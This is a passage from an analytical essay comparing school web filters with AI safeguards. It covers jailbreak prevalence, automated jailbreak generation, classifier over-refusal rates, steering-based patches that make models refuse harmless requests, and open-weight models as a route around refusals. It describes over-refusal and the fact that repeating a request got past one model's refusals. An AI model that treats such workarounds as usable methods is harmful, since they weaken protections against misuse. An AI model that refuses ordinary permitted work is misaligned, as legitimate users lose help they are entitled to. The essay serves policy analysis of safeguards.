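Many people try to get past a model's refusals without joining anything as organised as a forum. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024 and found that 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week. They then questioned 906 of these regular users, and about a quarter said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. Many had done it out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information.

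That would be about 9% of all adults in the country, far more than the number of people who posted jailbreaks in the 2023 collection. But the survey's definition was broad enough to include anyone who reworded a question and asked it again, whether or not that worked. The survey also had no question about where people got their methods, so it can't separate those who copied a jailbreak from those who made one up. Many of them probably improvised, since anyone who can hold a conversation can attempt a jailbreak, whereas getting round a school's blocklist takes a proxy or some other tool.

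Skilled attackers may not share their jailbreaks at all. A student gains friends or status by sharing a proxy and risks little more than losing it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon gains nothing from telling strangers about a jailbreak, and would lose it sooner by doing so. Public collections therefore probably overrepresent jailbreaks that people use for amusement and contain few of the ones that companies worry about most, so watching forums is a good way to find popular jailbreaks but a poor way to estimate how many dangerous ones exist.

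AI systems can also do much of the work of inventing jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* describes earlier research in which one model writes jailbreaks for another and refines them without human input. Another technique makes and tests many altered copies of existing jailbreaks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against older models such as Llama-2, even when it started with weak examples.

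The network still matters, because automated methods often started from jailbreaks that people had shared online, as Shen and colleagues pointed out. But if weak examples are good enough, an attacker needs much less from the forums than before. In the calculation above, such an attacker is a group of one. Nobody else can leak the jailbreak, so the company has to detect it from the requests alone.

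People may end up sharing tools that write jailbreaks rather than the jailbreaks themselves. Most would run tools that a few people had built, much as students installed Haselton's Circumventor at home. A company can also run a public tool and train its safeguards on the output. It cannot do this with a tool it has never seen, so an attacker who builds a good one has the same reason to keep it private as the student with a proxy at home.

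## What tighter blocking costs legitimate users

A broad patch stops workarounds that nobody has seen yet, but it can also block people who weren't trying to get round anything. Modesto's rule against invalid certificates, described by EdTech Magazine, could stop unlisted encrypted proxies, but it also blocked government agencies' sites, because badly run legitimate sites can have invalid certificates too. Similarly, the new classifier in Anthropic's patch for Claude Fable 5 also flagged more harmless coding requests.

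### Mistakes and broad policies

Modesto did not want to block the agencies, so the filter made a mistake. But a filter that stops a student from researching the economics of the pornography industry, an example from the National Academies committee, may just be enforcing the school's policy. Better software fixes only the mistakes, and if a policy is too broad, a more accurate filter will enforce it more thoroughly. *Fencing Out Knowledge* (Batch, 2014), a review for the American Library Association, describes a school district in Camdenton, Missouri, whose "sexuality" filter category blocked websites supportive of gay and transgender people but allowed hostile ones. A court ruled that this was unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination, and the district agreed to stop and to pay $125,000 in legal fees and costs.

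Filter vendors also had a reason to block a page when in doubt. On its visits, the National Academies committee learned that schools and libraries got many more complaints about pages the filter had missed than about pages it had wrongly blocked.

### Searching for health information

The Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy, ran one of the more careful tests of how much filters overblock. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues reported the results in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (*JAMA*, a medical journal, December 2002). They imitated teenagers' searches, 24 for health information and six for pornography, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three settings each.

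| Filter setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The setting mattered much more than the product. In this sample, moving from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one would block about 15 more pornographic sites and 89 more health sites, or six health sites for each pornographic one. The next step up would block about five more pornographic sites and 469 more health sites, or roughly 90 for each. The second ratio is very rough because it depends on a one-point difference between rounded percentages, but the increase from the first ratio is clearly steep.

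*See No Evil* (2002), KFF's summary of its own study, concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health searches if schools avoided the strictest settings. According to InternetNews, only one of the 20 school districts and library systems surveyed for the study used the least restrictive setting. Even at that setting, filters blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some search terms, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

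An average block rate of 1.4% can also be more noticeable to a student than it sounds. If each health site has an independent 1.4% chance of being blocked, a student who tries 50 of them has about an even chance of hitting at least one block. This may partly explain why, in a Kaiser survey cited by the National Academies committee, 46% of 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had blocked them from a site they believed was not pornographic.

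### Searching for the curriculum

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Online Policy Group ran a much larger test in 2003. They searched Google for every topic in the state-mandated curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina and collected up to 50 results for each. They then checked nearly a million pages against two popular filters, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl.

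At the settings the researchers thought schools were most likely to use, the filters blocked between 0.36% and 3.24% of the pages, close to Kaiser's results for the milder settings. At the most restrictive settings, the filters blocked 70% or more. That is far above Kaiser's 24%, perhaps because some of the filters' optional categories had little to do with sex. Bess, for example, had categories for online shops and for pages on free hosting services.

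EFF's best-known finding is that 97–99% of the blocked pages fell outside what federal law requires schools to block. In the sample behind that figure, the researchers thought the law covered three of 294 pages blocked by Bess and nine of 324 blocked by SurfControl. The stated margin of error for Bess, 0.3 percentage points, is too small for a sample of that size, but a wider margin would not change the conclusion much.

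The finding is weaker evidence about the filters' accuracy than it seems. Searches for school subjects rarely turn up pornography, so even a good filter would have few chances to block a page correctly. EFF also counted a block as wrong if the law did not require it, even if the school had deliberately chosen to block that category. EFF's finding that the filters had put between a third and a half of the blocked pages in the wrong category is a better guide to their mistakes. SurfControl, for instance, had classified a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit. Bess, by contrast, had correctly classified a page about a school's community partners as hosted on a free service, but there was little reason to block it.

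The searches also included topics that students probably wouldn't look up. In one high school's configuration, Bess blocked half the pages found for firearms and 46% of those found for pogo sticks, but blocking the pogo stick pages probably interfered with few assignments.

### What schools blocked later

Batch's review came out ten years after the Supreme Court upheld the filtering law. It drew on published studies, interviews with librarians and a symposium of more than 30 experts, so it is better evidence about how schools used filters than about error rates. It found that schools had gone well beyond what the law required by blocking whole social networks and, increasingly, any site where people could work together, including Google Docs. According to *Fencing Out Knowledge*, Benton's summary of the review, some districts blocked websites about China and Iran that were required reading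 for Advanced Placement courses.

The library association had gone to court to overturn the law, and Google, which helped pay for the review, owned some of the services that schools were blocking. But the review also includes some evidence that weakens the case against filtering. In national surveys by the education nonprofit Project Tomorrow, the share of teachers who said filters limited their access to websites fell from 45% in 2010 to 36% in the latest data, though it was still 58% among high school students. One in three parents thought the filters were not effective enough.

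For *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, the news site The Markup obtained filter records in 2024 from 16 school districts in 11 states, out of 26 districts it had asked. Their filters had logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month, including blocked advertisements and other parts of pages that students might never have noticed. Nobody judged how many of the blocks were mistakes, so the records don't give an overblocking rate. The Markup had also chosen many of the districts because they had banned library books, so they were probably stricter than average.

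The records better show what schools were trying to block. In the thirteen districts that shared categories, the most commonly blocked were games and social media, along with advertisements, entertainment, audio and video, and search engines. Pornography and nudity did not reach the top ten in any district. Most of the blocking was therefore local policy, though some was plainly accidental. One Georgia district with a fairly narrow policy had blocked videos about Picasso, a physics lesson, and children's songs about the days of the week.

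In a 2024 national survey by Laird and colleagues, 71% of students whose schools used filters said the filter had blocked something they needed for an assignment, and 46% said it had hindered an assignment at least three times in the past school year. Among teachers, who have less reason than students to blame the filter for unfinished homework, 68% also reported that filters had blocked material students needed. One 15-year-old told The Markup that her Spanish teacher had to abandon a lesson on newscasts because the filter blocked every link he had chosen from the broadcaster Telemundo.

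### Getting round the filter to do homework

A student who cannot open a page for an assignment has a good reason to get around the filter, and probably feels less guilty about it than one who wants to play games. Brooke O'Dell, a high school student in Missouri, told The Markup that she opened blocked pages using her phone's mobile connection, then emailed documents to herself or copied the text into a Google Doc that she could read on her school laptop. She had recently done this for a project on *Jane Eyre*.

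Asking the school to unblock a page was often harder. Only three of the 16 districts let students ask directly, and three more accepted requests through teachers. In 2002, teachers had told the National Academies committee that district offices were slow to act on requests and often refused them. The committee also thought that an "access denied" message with no explanation might make a student more determined to find the page on another device.

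Once students know a workaround, they can use it for anything. A student who finds a proxy while researching a history essay can also use it to open game sites, and can pass it on to friends who don't need it for schoolwork. Schools also find it harder to treat proxy use as a sign of misbehaviour if some of their best students depend on proxies.

There is good evidence that some students get around filters to do schoolwork, but very little evidence of how many do. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, most students reported blocked schoolwork and most reported using workarounds, but the published figures don't give the students' reasons or show whether the two groups were mostly the same students. Most of the workarounds could have been for games and social networks. O'Dell's method, using a phone, also avoids the filter without breaking it and doesn't teach anyone to set up a proxy.

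The National Academies committee found that students without internet access at home seemed to accept the filter and adapted to it, even when it blocked valuable information. Overblocking probably pushed students with a phone or another connection towards workarounds and left the others without the blocked pages. A better test would compare workaround use before and after a district unblocked educational sites but kept blocking games.

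### When nearly all requests are harmless

AI companies face a more extreme version of the problem EFF's curriculum searches showed, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose a very accurate classifier screens 100 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

| Type of request | Total | Blocked | Let through |
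|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

The service refuses about 100,000 legitimate requests a day, and only 990 of its 100,989 daily blocks, about 1%, stop harmful requests. Catching every harmful request would barely change that share. For half the blocks to be right, the company would have to wrongly block only one in 100,000 legitimate requests, about a hundredth of the current rate.

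Suppose lowering the threshold catches five of the ten harmful requests the company was missing but doubles the number of wrong blocks. The company then refuses 20,000 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That might be worth it if the harmful request could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if it would only make the model swear.

Published rates are of the same order of magnitude as the invented one. Sharma and colleagues reported that the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers suitable for everyday use raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. On 100 million requests a day, that would mean 380,000 extra refusals with the first system and 50,000 refusals with the newer one. Some of the measured refusals may have been correct, so these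 figures are upper limits on the rate of mistaken refusals. Both are also Anthropic's own figures for its own traffic, and a service with more biologists or programmers among its users could have a higher rate.

### The side effects of repairing a model

An average over all traffic can also hide harm to legitimate users whose requests resemble the jailbreak a company is trying to stop. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 400 cases in which openly available models had given usable answers to harmful requests, 50 for each of eight models. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests that resembled the original. Five of the harmless requests kept the original's structure and five reused its most suspicious words. For example, if the original asked how to silence a pistol with household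 materials, one harmless request might ask how to silence a squeaky door with them, and another might ask when silencers were invented.

The researchers tested four versions of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. They wanted the model to refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the harmless ones. The table shows the share of each kind of request that two of the models refused.

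| Method | Qwen 3B: harmful refused | Qwen 3B: harmless refused | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1% | 1.4% | 18.2% | 1.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 5.8% | 65.8% | 5.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 15.6% | 87.6% | 13.3% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 17.6% | 58.5% | 23.2% |
| AST | 95.6% | 33.2% | 87.1% | 71.6% |

AST, the bluntest method, pushes the model towards refusing every request, harmful or not. On Gemma, it stopped slightly fewer harmful requests than AdaSteer and refused more than five times as many harmless ones. On Qwen, AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many harmful requests as AST and refused far fewer harmless ones. A repair doesn't have to refuse this many harmless requests, but a developer who measured only the harmful ones could easily choose the wrong method.

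An ordinary test of ability can also miss the damage. In another model, Llama 8B, CAST lowered the score on a broad multiple-choice exam by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the answer rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones by 26.3 points. Some repairs made models refuse harmless requests because of their words, much as keyword filters had blocked pages about breast cancer. Others made models refuse requests because of their structure, even after the researchers had replaced the harmful subject.

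These rates do not describe a chatbot's ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose harmless requests that were unusually easy to confuse with harmful ones. The models in the main tests were also small, and the retrained classifiers that AI companies use may have different side effects. Canesse and colleagues measured the damage around one repaired failure at a time. They leave open how the damage builds up when a developer repairs many failures, which matters a great deal for a company that patches jailbreaks one by one.

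### Keeping the classifiers narrow

Defenders of classifiers reply that guarding only a few very dangerous subjects can keep the burden on legitimate users low. Someone asking for a recipe or help with a cover letter should never trigger a classifier for biological weapons. The 0.05% refusal rate suggests that this approach can work. Sending a doubtful request to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, reduces the burden further because the user still gets an answer.

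This reply holds for most users, but less well for people who work in the guarded subjects. If all 100,000 wrong blocks in the example fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology or computer security, the service would refuse about 10% of those requests. The Kaiser study found the same unevenness, with filters blocking little on average but blocking searches about sexual health much more often.

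Biologists and security researchers might then have the same reason to learn workarounds as students whose homework is blocked. There is less evidence for this than there is for schools. Many of the chatbot users Grosse and Ebert surveyed had tried to get past a refusal, but the figures don't show how many of those refusals were mistakes. A biologist's repeated rewording of an innocent question may also look much like a jailbreak attempt to a classifier.

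Wrongful refusals also stay rare only if companies guard just a few subjects. Ten classifiers that each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of requests would together wrongly refuse 0.5%. American schools began with a law that covered three kinds of images, and many went on to block games, social networks and shared documents.

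## Why leaky filters stayed in place

Schools have kept internet filters for more than two decades, even though the filters blocked useful pages and determined students got around them. Stopping those students was only one of the filters' purposes, and probably a minor one for many schools.

### Discounts and complaints

Schools must run a filter to get the E-Rate discount on internet access, but the discount does not depend on how many students get past it. A school would therefore lose money by removing a leaky filter and get no extra discount for buying a better one.

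For about a year, it looked as if the courts might weaken this incentive, at least for libraries. In May 2002 a federal court struck down the law's library provisions because filters blocked too much lawful speech. NTIA's *Study of Technology Protection Measures in Section 1703* (2003), a report to Congress by a Commerce Department agency, reports that the Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003. Four justices held that Congress could attach such a condition to its money, partly because libraries already left pornography out of their other collections.

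Federal money can't be the whole explanation, since most schools already had a filter when the law passed. The National Academies committee visited schools and asked staff why they had filters, taking care not to suggest an answer. In virtually every school, staff said they had them mainly to avoid controversy, or liability for exposing children to sexually explicit material. The committee conceded that some may have thought protecting students was too obvious to mention. But in most of the schools and libraries it visited, staff also said filters did very little to protect students, who mostly had unfiltered access elsewhere. That makes their answer about liability easier to believe.

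A filter can serve this purpose while stopping hardly anyone. One public library system had filters on only 10% to 20% of its internet terminals and made no special effort to guide children towards them. It could still tell the community that it provided filtered access, and this seems to have satisfied the local government. Similarly, if a student reaches pornography through a proxy, the school can argue to an angry parent that it took precautions and the student broke the rules, which is a much better answer than admitting it had no filter.

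Filters were also fairly popular. In a Kaiser survey cited by the committee, about two-thirds of teenagers and young adults supported the filtering law after hearing it described. Support was no lower among those who had been blocked by a filter.

### Accidents, casual users and teachers

Workarounds hardly matter when the aim is to prevent accidents, because a student who isn't looking for pornography won't use a proxy to reach it. In the early years of the web, people trying to reach the White House often typed whitehouse.com instead of whitehouse.gov and arrived at a pornographic site. Most filters soon blocked that address, although many other legitimate sites also had pornographic sites at similar addresses. Filters could help prevent these accidental visits. The committee noted that warning students about the rules did much less to prevent them, although it could deter deliberate visits.

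A filter was much weaker against someone who wanted sexual images, because any of thousands of pages would usually satisfy them, and the filter was unlikely to have blocked every one.

Other students would open a game if it were one click away but wouldn't spend ten minutes looking for a proxy. Teachers told the committee that filters helped keep students on task by removing some of these distractions. A small obstacle is plausibly enough to stop a bored student, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. Surveys about workarounds record whether students have used one, so they miss those who saw a block page and gave up.

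Filters also spared teachers and librarians some unpleasant work. Without a filter, an adult had to notice what was on the screen, confront the student and explain which rule the student had broken. Many found these confrontations stressful, and some were uncomfortable looking at the images. A filter that stopped most attempts prevented most of these confrontations, even if a few students always got through.

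### The government's evaluation in 2003

Congress had asked NTIA to find out whether filters and similar tools met schools' needs. The agency invited public comments and received 42, from schools, libraries, associations, academics and companies that sold filters. It concluded that the available technology could meet "most, if not all" of the needs described in the comments.

This is weak evidence that filters worked well, because NTIA based its conclusion on the comments. The main figures on effectiveness came from 26 laboratory evaluations carried out between 1995 and 2001, of which 19 found filters effective, four had mixed results and three found them ineffective. The filtering company N2H2 submitted these results, and David Burt, its spokesman in the dispute over Circumventor, compiled them.

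The details were also less favourable than NTIA's conclusion. NTIA acknowledged that some teachers struggled to reach material they needed, and that some schools thought they had too little say over what the products blocked. In a poll by an association for school technology staff, members reported that requests to override a block were answered in anywhere from less than five minutes to a week. Some schools had no procedure for such requests. NTIA thought vendors could help by training staff to use the products' existing features. It also recommended that Congress widen the legal definition of protection technology to include tools other than filters.

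NTIA listed six needs, including protecting children, reaching educational material and making decisions locally. Stopping students who were trying to get round the filter was not among them. A product could therefore do quite well in this evaluation while letting those students through.

### Home filters and what adolescents saw

Whether filters reduce what young people see is a separate question, and the best-known studies of it concern homes. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), analysed interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their parents. 115 parents used a filter on the home network, 277 did not, and 123 did not know. The adolescents said whether they had had any of seven bad experiences online in the past year, such as seeing something frightening or being cheated out of money. The researchers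 found no sign that filters protected them.

Zawya (2017), a news site, reported that 17% of adolescents with filters and 22% of those without had had such an experience. The study included so few families that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but it could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Web filters can also do little to prevent several of the experiences, such as someone else using the adolescent's password.

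*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), a second paper by Przybylski and Nash, is a better test because it covers only sexual material. The researchers first used data collected in 2010 from 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, nearly all in the European Union. They then surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 or 15 and their parents, after publicly registering their analysis plan. The first survey covered what the adolescents had seen in the past year, and the second covered the past six months.

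| Material seen | 2010, no filter | 2010, filter | Households per child protected, 2010 | UK, no filter | UK, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| Intimate body parts | 12% | 8% | 26 | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 | 39% | 39% |

The fourth column is the number of households that would have to use a filter for one more child to avoid the material. Przybylski and Nash borrowed this measure from medicine, where doctors like it to be below 10, and concluded that the benefit was too small to matter in practice. The medical standard is demanding for something as cheap and harmless as many home filters, but less so if the filter also blocks health information that a teenager needs.

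The benefit in 2010 was probably even smaller than it looks. Parents of younger children were more likely to use filters, and younger children saw less sexual material anyway. 7.5% of 11-year-olds had seen any, compared with 35.4% of 16-year-olds. If the year groups were equal in size, age alone would account for about three points of the seven-point gap between homes with and without filters.

In the British survey, the overall difference disappeared. Adolescents in homes with filters were about twice as likely to have seen violent sexual material than those in homes without them. Filters are unlikely to have caused this. Some parents may have turned one on because they were already worried about what their child was watching, which could also hide a real benefit in the other results. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit of about six percentage points.

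The researchers' description of filters as "entirely ineffective" is therefore too strong, though they did call for randomised trials to settle the question. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds*, also leaves out the paper's warning that the questions could cover health information or music videos. Still, the two surveys make it hard to believe that home filters greatly reduced what teenagers saw.

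Przybylski and Nash asked whether government-funded filtering in schools was still worth the money. They can't answer this from their data, because a school filter is also meant to prevent complaints and keep lessons on track. The surveys covered everything adolescents had seen, wherever they had seen it, so a filter could block nearly every bad page on one connection and make little difference to that total if another was available.

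### The phone in the student's pocket

The first unfiltered alternative was usually a computer at home. In late 1999, about 27% of American children aged 2 to 17 had internet access at home. In a 2001 magazine survey of 600 families cited by the National Academies committee, only 26% used parental controls of any kind. But students had to wait until after school to use a home computer.

Phones with mobile data removed the wait. Suppose students make 100 attempts to reach blocked material on school laptops, and the filter stops 90 of them. If 60% of the students it stops then open the same page on a phone, 54 more attempts succeed and only 36 fail. The filter's success rate is 90%, but it prevents just 36% of attempts. In general, if the filter stops a share b of attempts and a share s of blocked students switch to something else, it prevents

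b × (1 − s)

| Attempts the filter stops | Blocked students who switch | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% |
| 70% | 20% | 56% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a better filter may help little. Stopping 99% of attempts instead of 90% prevents about four more in every 100 from succeeding, while reducing the share of blocked students who switch to an alternative from 60% to 20% prevents 36 more. Even a filter that stops only 70% of attempts does better when students have few alternatives than a nearly perfect one does when they have many. A school worried mainly about liability might still prefer the nearly perfect filter, since it is easier to blame a school for what happens on its own laptops.

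School phone bans reduce switching, though that is not usually their stated purpose. As recently as 2018, American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) counted 35 states with laws or policies on phones by late 2025, 22 of them passed that year. *Map shows states banning phones in classrooms as Pennsylvania signs bill* (Greenwood, 2026) counts at least 40 by July 2026. Pennsylvania's law, signed that October, bans phones for the whole school day, including lunch, and schools have until the start of the 2027–28 year to comply. The governor cited distraction and lost time with other people.

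How much a phone ban reduces switching probably depends on when it applies and where phones are stored, the two features Wallace (2026) uses to classify bans in *Student Cellphone Bans Differ by Time of Ban and Place of Storage*. If a ban covers only lessons, students can open blocked pages at lunch, and if they keep their phones in their bags, some will use them anyway. Locked pouches are stricter. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.3 million students and found that bans using pouches raised yearly progress in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations, equivalent to one or two extra weeks of teaching. The study measured test scores, so it doesn't show whether students saw less blocked material.

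A phone ban also ends when students go home. During the school day, it may make the filter more important, if DNSFilter is right that students without phones turn to their school laptops.

### Open-weight models

AI companies have a similar problem with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can modify such a model to remove its safety controls. The developer can't run a classifier on users' computers, has no accounts to suspend, and can't recall the copies.

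Someone whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can therefore try an open-weight model, and switching need not be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times.

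A phone opens the same page that the school filter blocked, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. If an open-weight model can do a task, a closed model's refusal mostly sends the user elsewhere. Safeguards on closed models therefore matter mainly for tasks that open-weight models can't do.

In autumn 2026, open-weight models were about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that October's leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the models it tested, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

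In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. On hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.

These estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions published on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions. AISI itself cautions that the hacking figures may not hold for biology.

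The danger that safeguards can prevent during a six-month gap between closed and open models varies widely with what the newest closed models can do. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Safeguards on those two models protected more than safeguards on a model that was only slightly better than its predecessor. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's refusal to do the same would do little to stop someone with $1,000 to spend.

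Refusals probably still stop casual users, as school filters do. A person who asks for a phishing email on impulse may not bother to find another model. But someone with a serious plan has good reason to look, and jailbreaks matter most for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do.

### When one success is too many

Schools could tolerate leaky filters partly because most of the harms the filters were meant to prevent add up gradually. A filter that halves the number of lessons students spend playing games prevents roughly half the harm, and nobody expects it to stop every game. Some misuse of AI is similar. A safeguard that stops nine in ten phishing emails is well worth having, as long as the sender can't easily get them elsewhere.

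Other misuse could be disastrous the first time it succeeds, so Peng and colleagues warned that rapid patching might not be enough against it. Suppose people try 1,000 times a year to get a certain kind of help, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts stopped | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Almost 100% |
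| 99% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

Blocking 99% of jailbreak attempts instead of 90% prevents nine-tenths of the remaining harm if people are seeking help with phishing emails. If they are seeking the missing step in making a biological weapon, the same improvement achieves almost nothing if somebody still succeeds. The number of attempts matters just as much. With only ten serious attempts a year, blocking 99% would leave about a 10% chance of a success that year. Companies can improve their safeguards, but they have much less influence over how many people want to build a weapon, and they don't know the number.

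As Peng and colleagues pointed out, a safeguard's usefulness also depends on how many exchanges an attacker needs. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of noticing each harmful exchange and cutting off the attacker. Someone who needs two exchanges finishes unnoticed 81% of the time, compared with 12% for someone who needs 20. An imperfect safeguard is therefore much more useful against a project that takes weeks of help than against a single dangerous answer.

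Open-weight models make disastrous misuse even harder to prevent. A safeguard against phishing remains useful in proportion to the number of people who don't switch to an open-weight model, but with a weapon, one capable person switching may be enough. The safeguard can therefore prevent a disaster only until an open-weight model has the same ability. After that, its main benefit is the delay it has already provided. AISI describes the gap in hacking as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Several months are quite useful for repairing software, but probably much less useful for preparing hospitals and vaccines for a new disease.

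## How schools added supervision to blocking

Filters stopped accidents and casual attempts, but schools still had to deal with the students who got through. Schools also worried about problems no web filter could address, such as a student writing about suicide in a school document. They turned to several quite different kinds of supervision to handle both.

| Arrangement | How it works | When schools turned to it |
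|---|---|---|
| An adult in the room | A teacher or librarian looks at the screens and steps in | From the start; by 2003 one Minnesota district relied on it to leave some computers unfiltered |
| Logs tied to named users | The school records what each user opens and can search the record later | In Modesto by 2008; in English guidance by 2023 |
| Warn and log | The user sees a warning and may continue, and the system records the visit | In Modesto by 2008, for staff only |
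| Automated alerts | Software scans what students type and open, and notifies an adult | American purchases rose every year from 2013 |
| Teaching | Pupils learn to judge sites and strangers for themselves | Recommended in 2002; a condition of American discounts under a 2008 law |

The table includes teaching because critics of filters often wanted it alongside supervision, as Nancy Willard did when she commented on Circumventor in 2003. Teaching is not strictly supervision, since nobody watches or records anything.

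### An adult in the room

The 7,000-student school district of Mankato, Minnesota, set its filter to the minimum that federal law required. Its technology director, Doug Johnson, told Trotter that filters spared people the nuisance of running into pornography by accident but gave "a false sense of security". Each school also kept one unfiltered computer in a supervised spot in its media centre for teachers and students. Students could use it to open a blocked page instead of looking for a proxy.

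Mankato's approach was an easy way to deal with overblocking, but it is hard to reconcile with the law, which lets staff switch off the filter only for adults. Another school that copied it might have had trouble certifying that it met the conditions for its discount.

Supervision also depended on where the computers were. In almost every filter bypass that Modesto's IT department investigated, the student had used a computer in the corner of a classroom or in a back room. EdTech Magazine advised schools to place computers where a teacher could walk past them, and to equip large labs with software that showed one adult a small image of every screen.

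The UK Safer Internet Centre, which advises British schools, assesses in-person monitoring in *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026). This approach suits low-risk situations, ideally with one adult per child. It works less well with large groups or mobile devices, and students often change what is on the screen when an adult comes near. But the adult can respond at once and turn the incident into a lesson.

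It also ends when the student takes the laptop home. By the 2021–22 school year, 95% of American teachers said their school or district provided students with laptops, tablets or Chromebooks, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022).

### Named logs and warnings

Modesto's filter sent its logs every hour to a separate machine, which stored them in a searchable database. Staff could run a ready-made report on the top offenders or trace how any user had reached a page. This helped when a student said that a site had popped up on its own. Penalties ranged from a warning to expulsion, or to dismissal for employees.

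A student facing only a filter can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, because failures have no consequences. Logs make repeated attempts riskier, because each one gives staff another chance to notice, and they need to notice only once. Suppose staff notice one forbidden visit in 20. If a student makes one such visit a week, staff have about an 84% chance of catching that student at least once in a 36-week school year. This assumes that every visit leaves a record, which a visit on the student's own phone does not.

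It also depends on somebody reading the logs, and the staff of the Australian high school that Turner studied do not seem to have done so. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* warns that such reports can be hard to understand and may take specialist knowledge to analyse. If several students share a login, the school may not be able to tell which of them visited a site.

Modesto replaced most blocks with a warning for teachers and other staff, though pornography remained blocked. Someone who wanted a YouTube video for a lesson saw a notice that the site might break district policy, and could click through. Everything that person then opened on the site was flagged in the logs. If the filter had listed a page by mistake, staff could open it with one extra click instead of sending a request to the district office.

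Modesto did not offer students the same arrangement. A warning works only on people who have something to lose and believe someone will check, which is more often true of employees than of bored 14-year-olds. Still, a logged warning might have been better than a block for a student trying to finish an essay, and it would have given the school a record of which blocked pages students needed.

### Teaching children to swim

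The National Academies committee made the best-known argument for teaching in its 2002 report. It said that fences, locks and alarms all help protect children from swimming pools, but that the most important protection is to teach them to swim. A filter resembles the fence, and monitoring resembles the alarm. A child who can swim still has that ability at a friend's house, where the parents' fence and alarm don't help.

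Since the committee expected determined teenagers to get round any filter, it thought adults had to reduce the number who wanted to. It thought monitoring had a clear advantage over filtering because children kept control of their choices and could learn from bad ones. But this worked only if an adult then explained what was wrong. If the adult merely punished the child, the behaviour might resume as soon as nobody was watching. Secret monitoring also could not deter a child who did not know about it, and a parent who acted on what they found risked revealing the monitoring.

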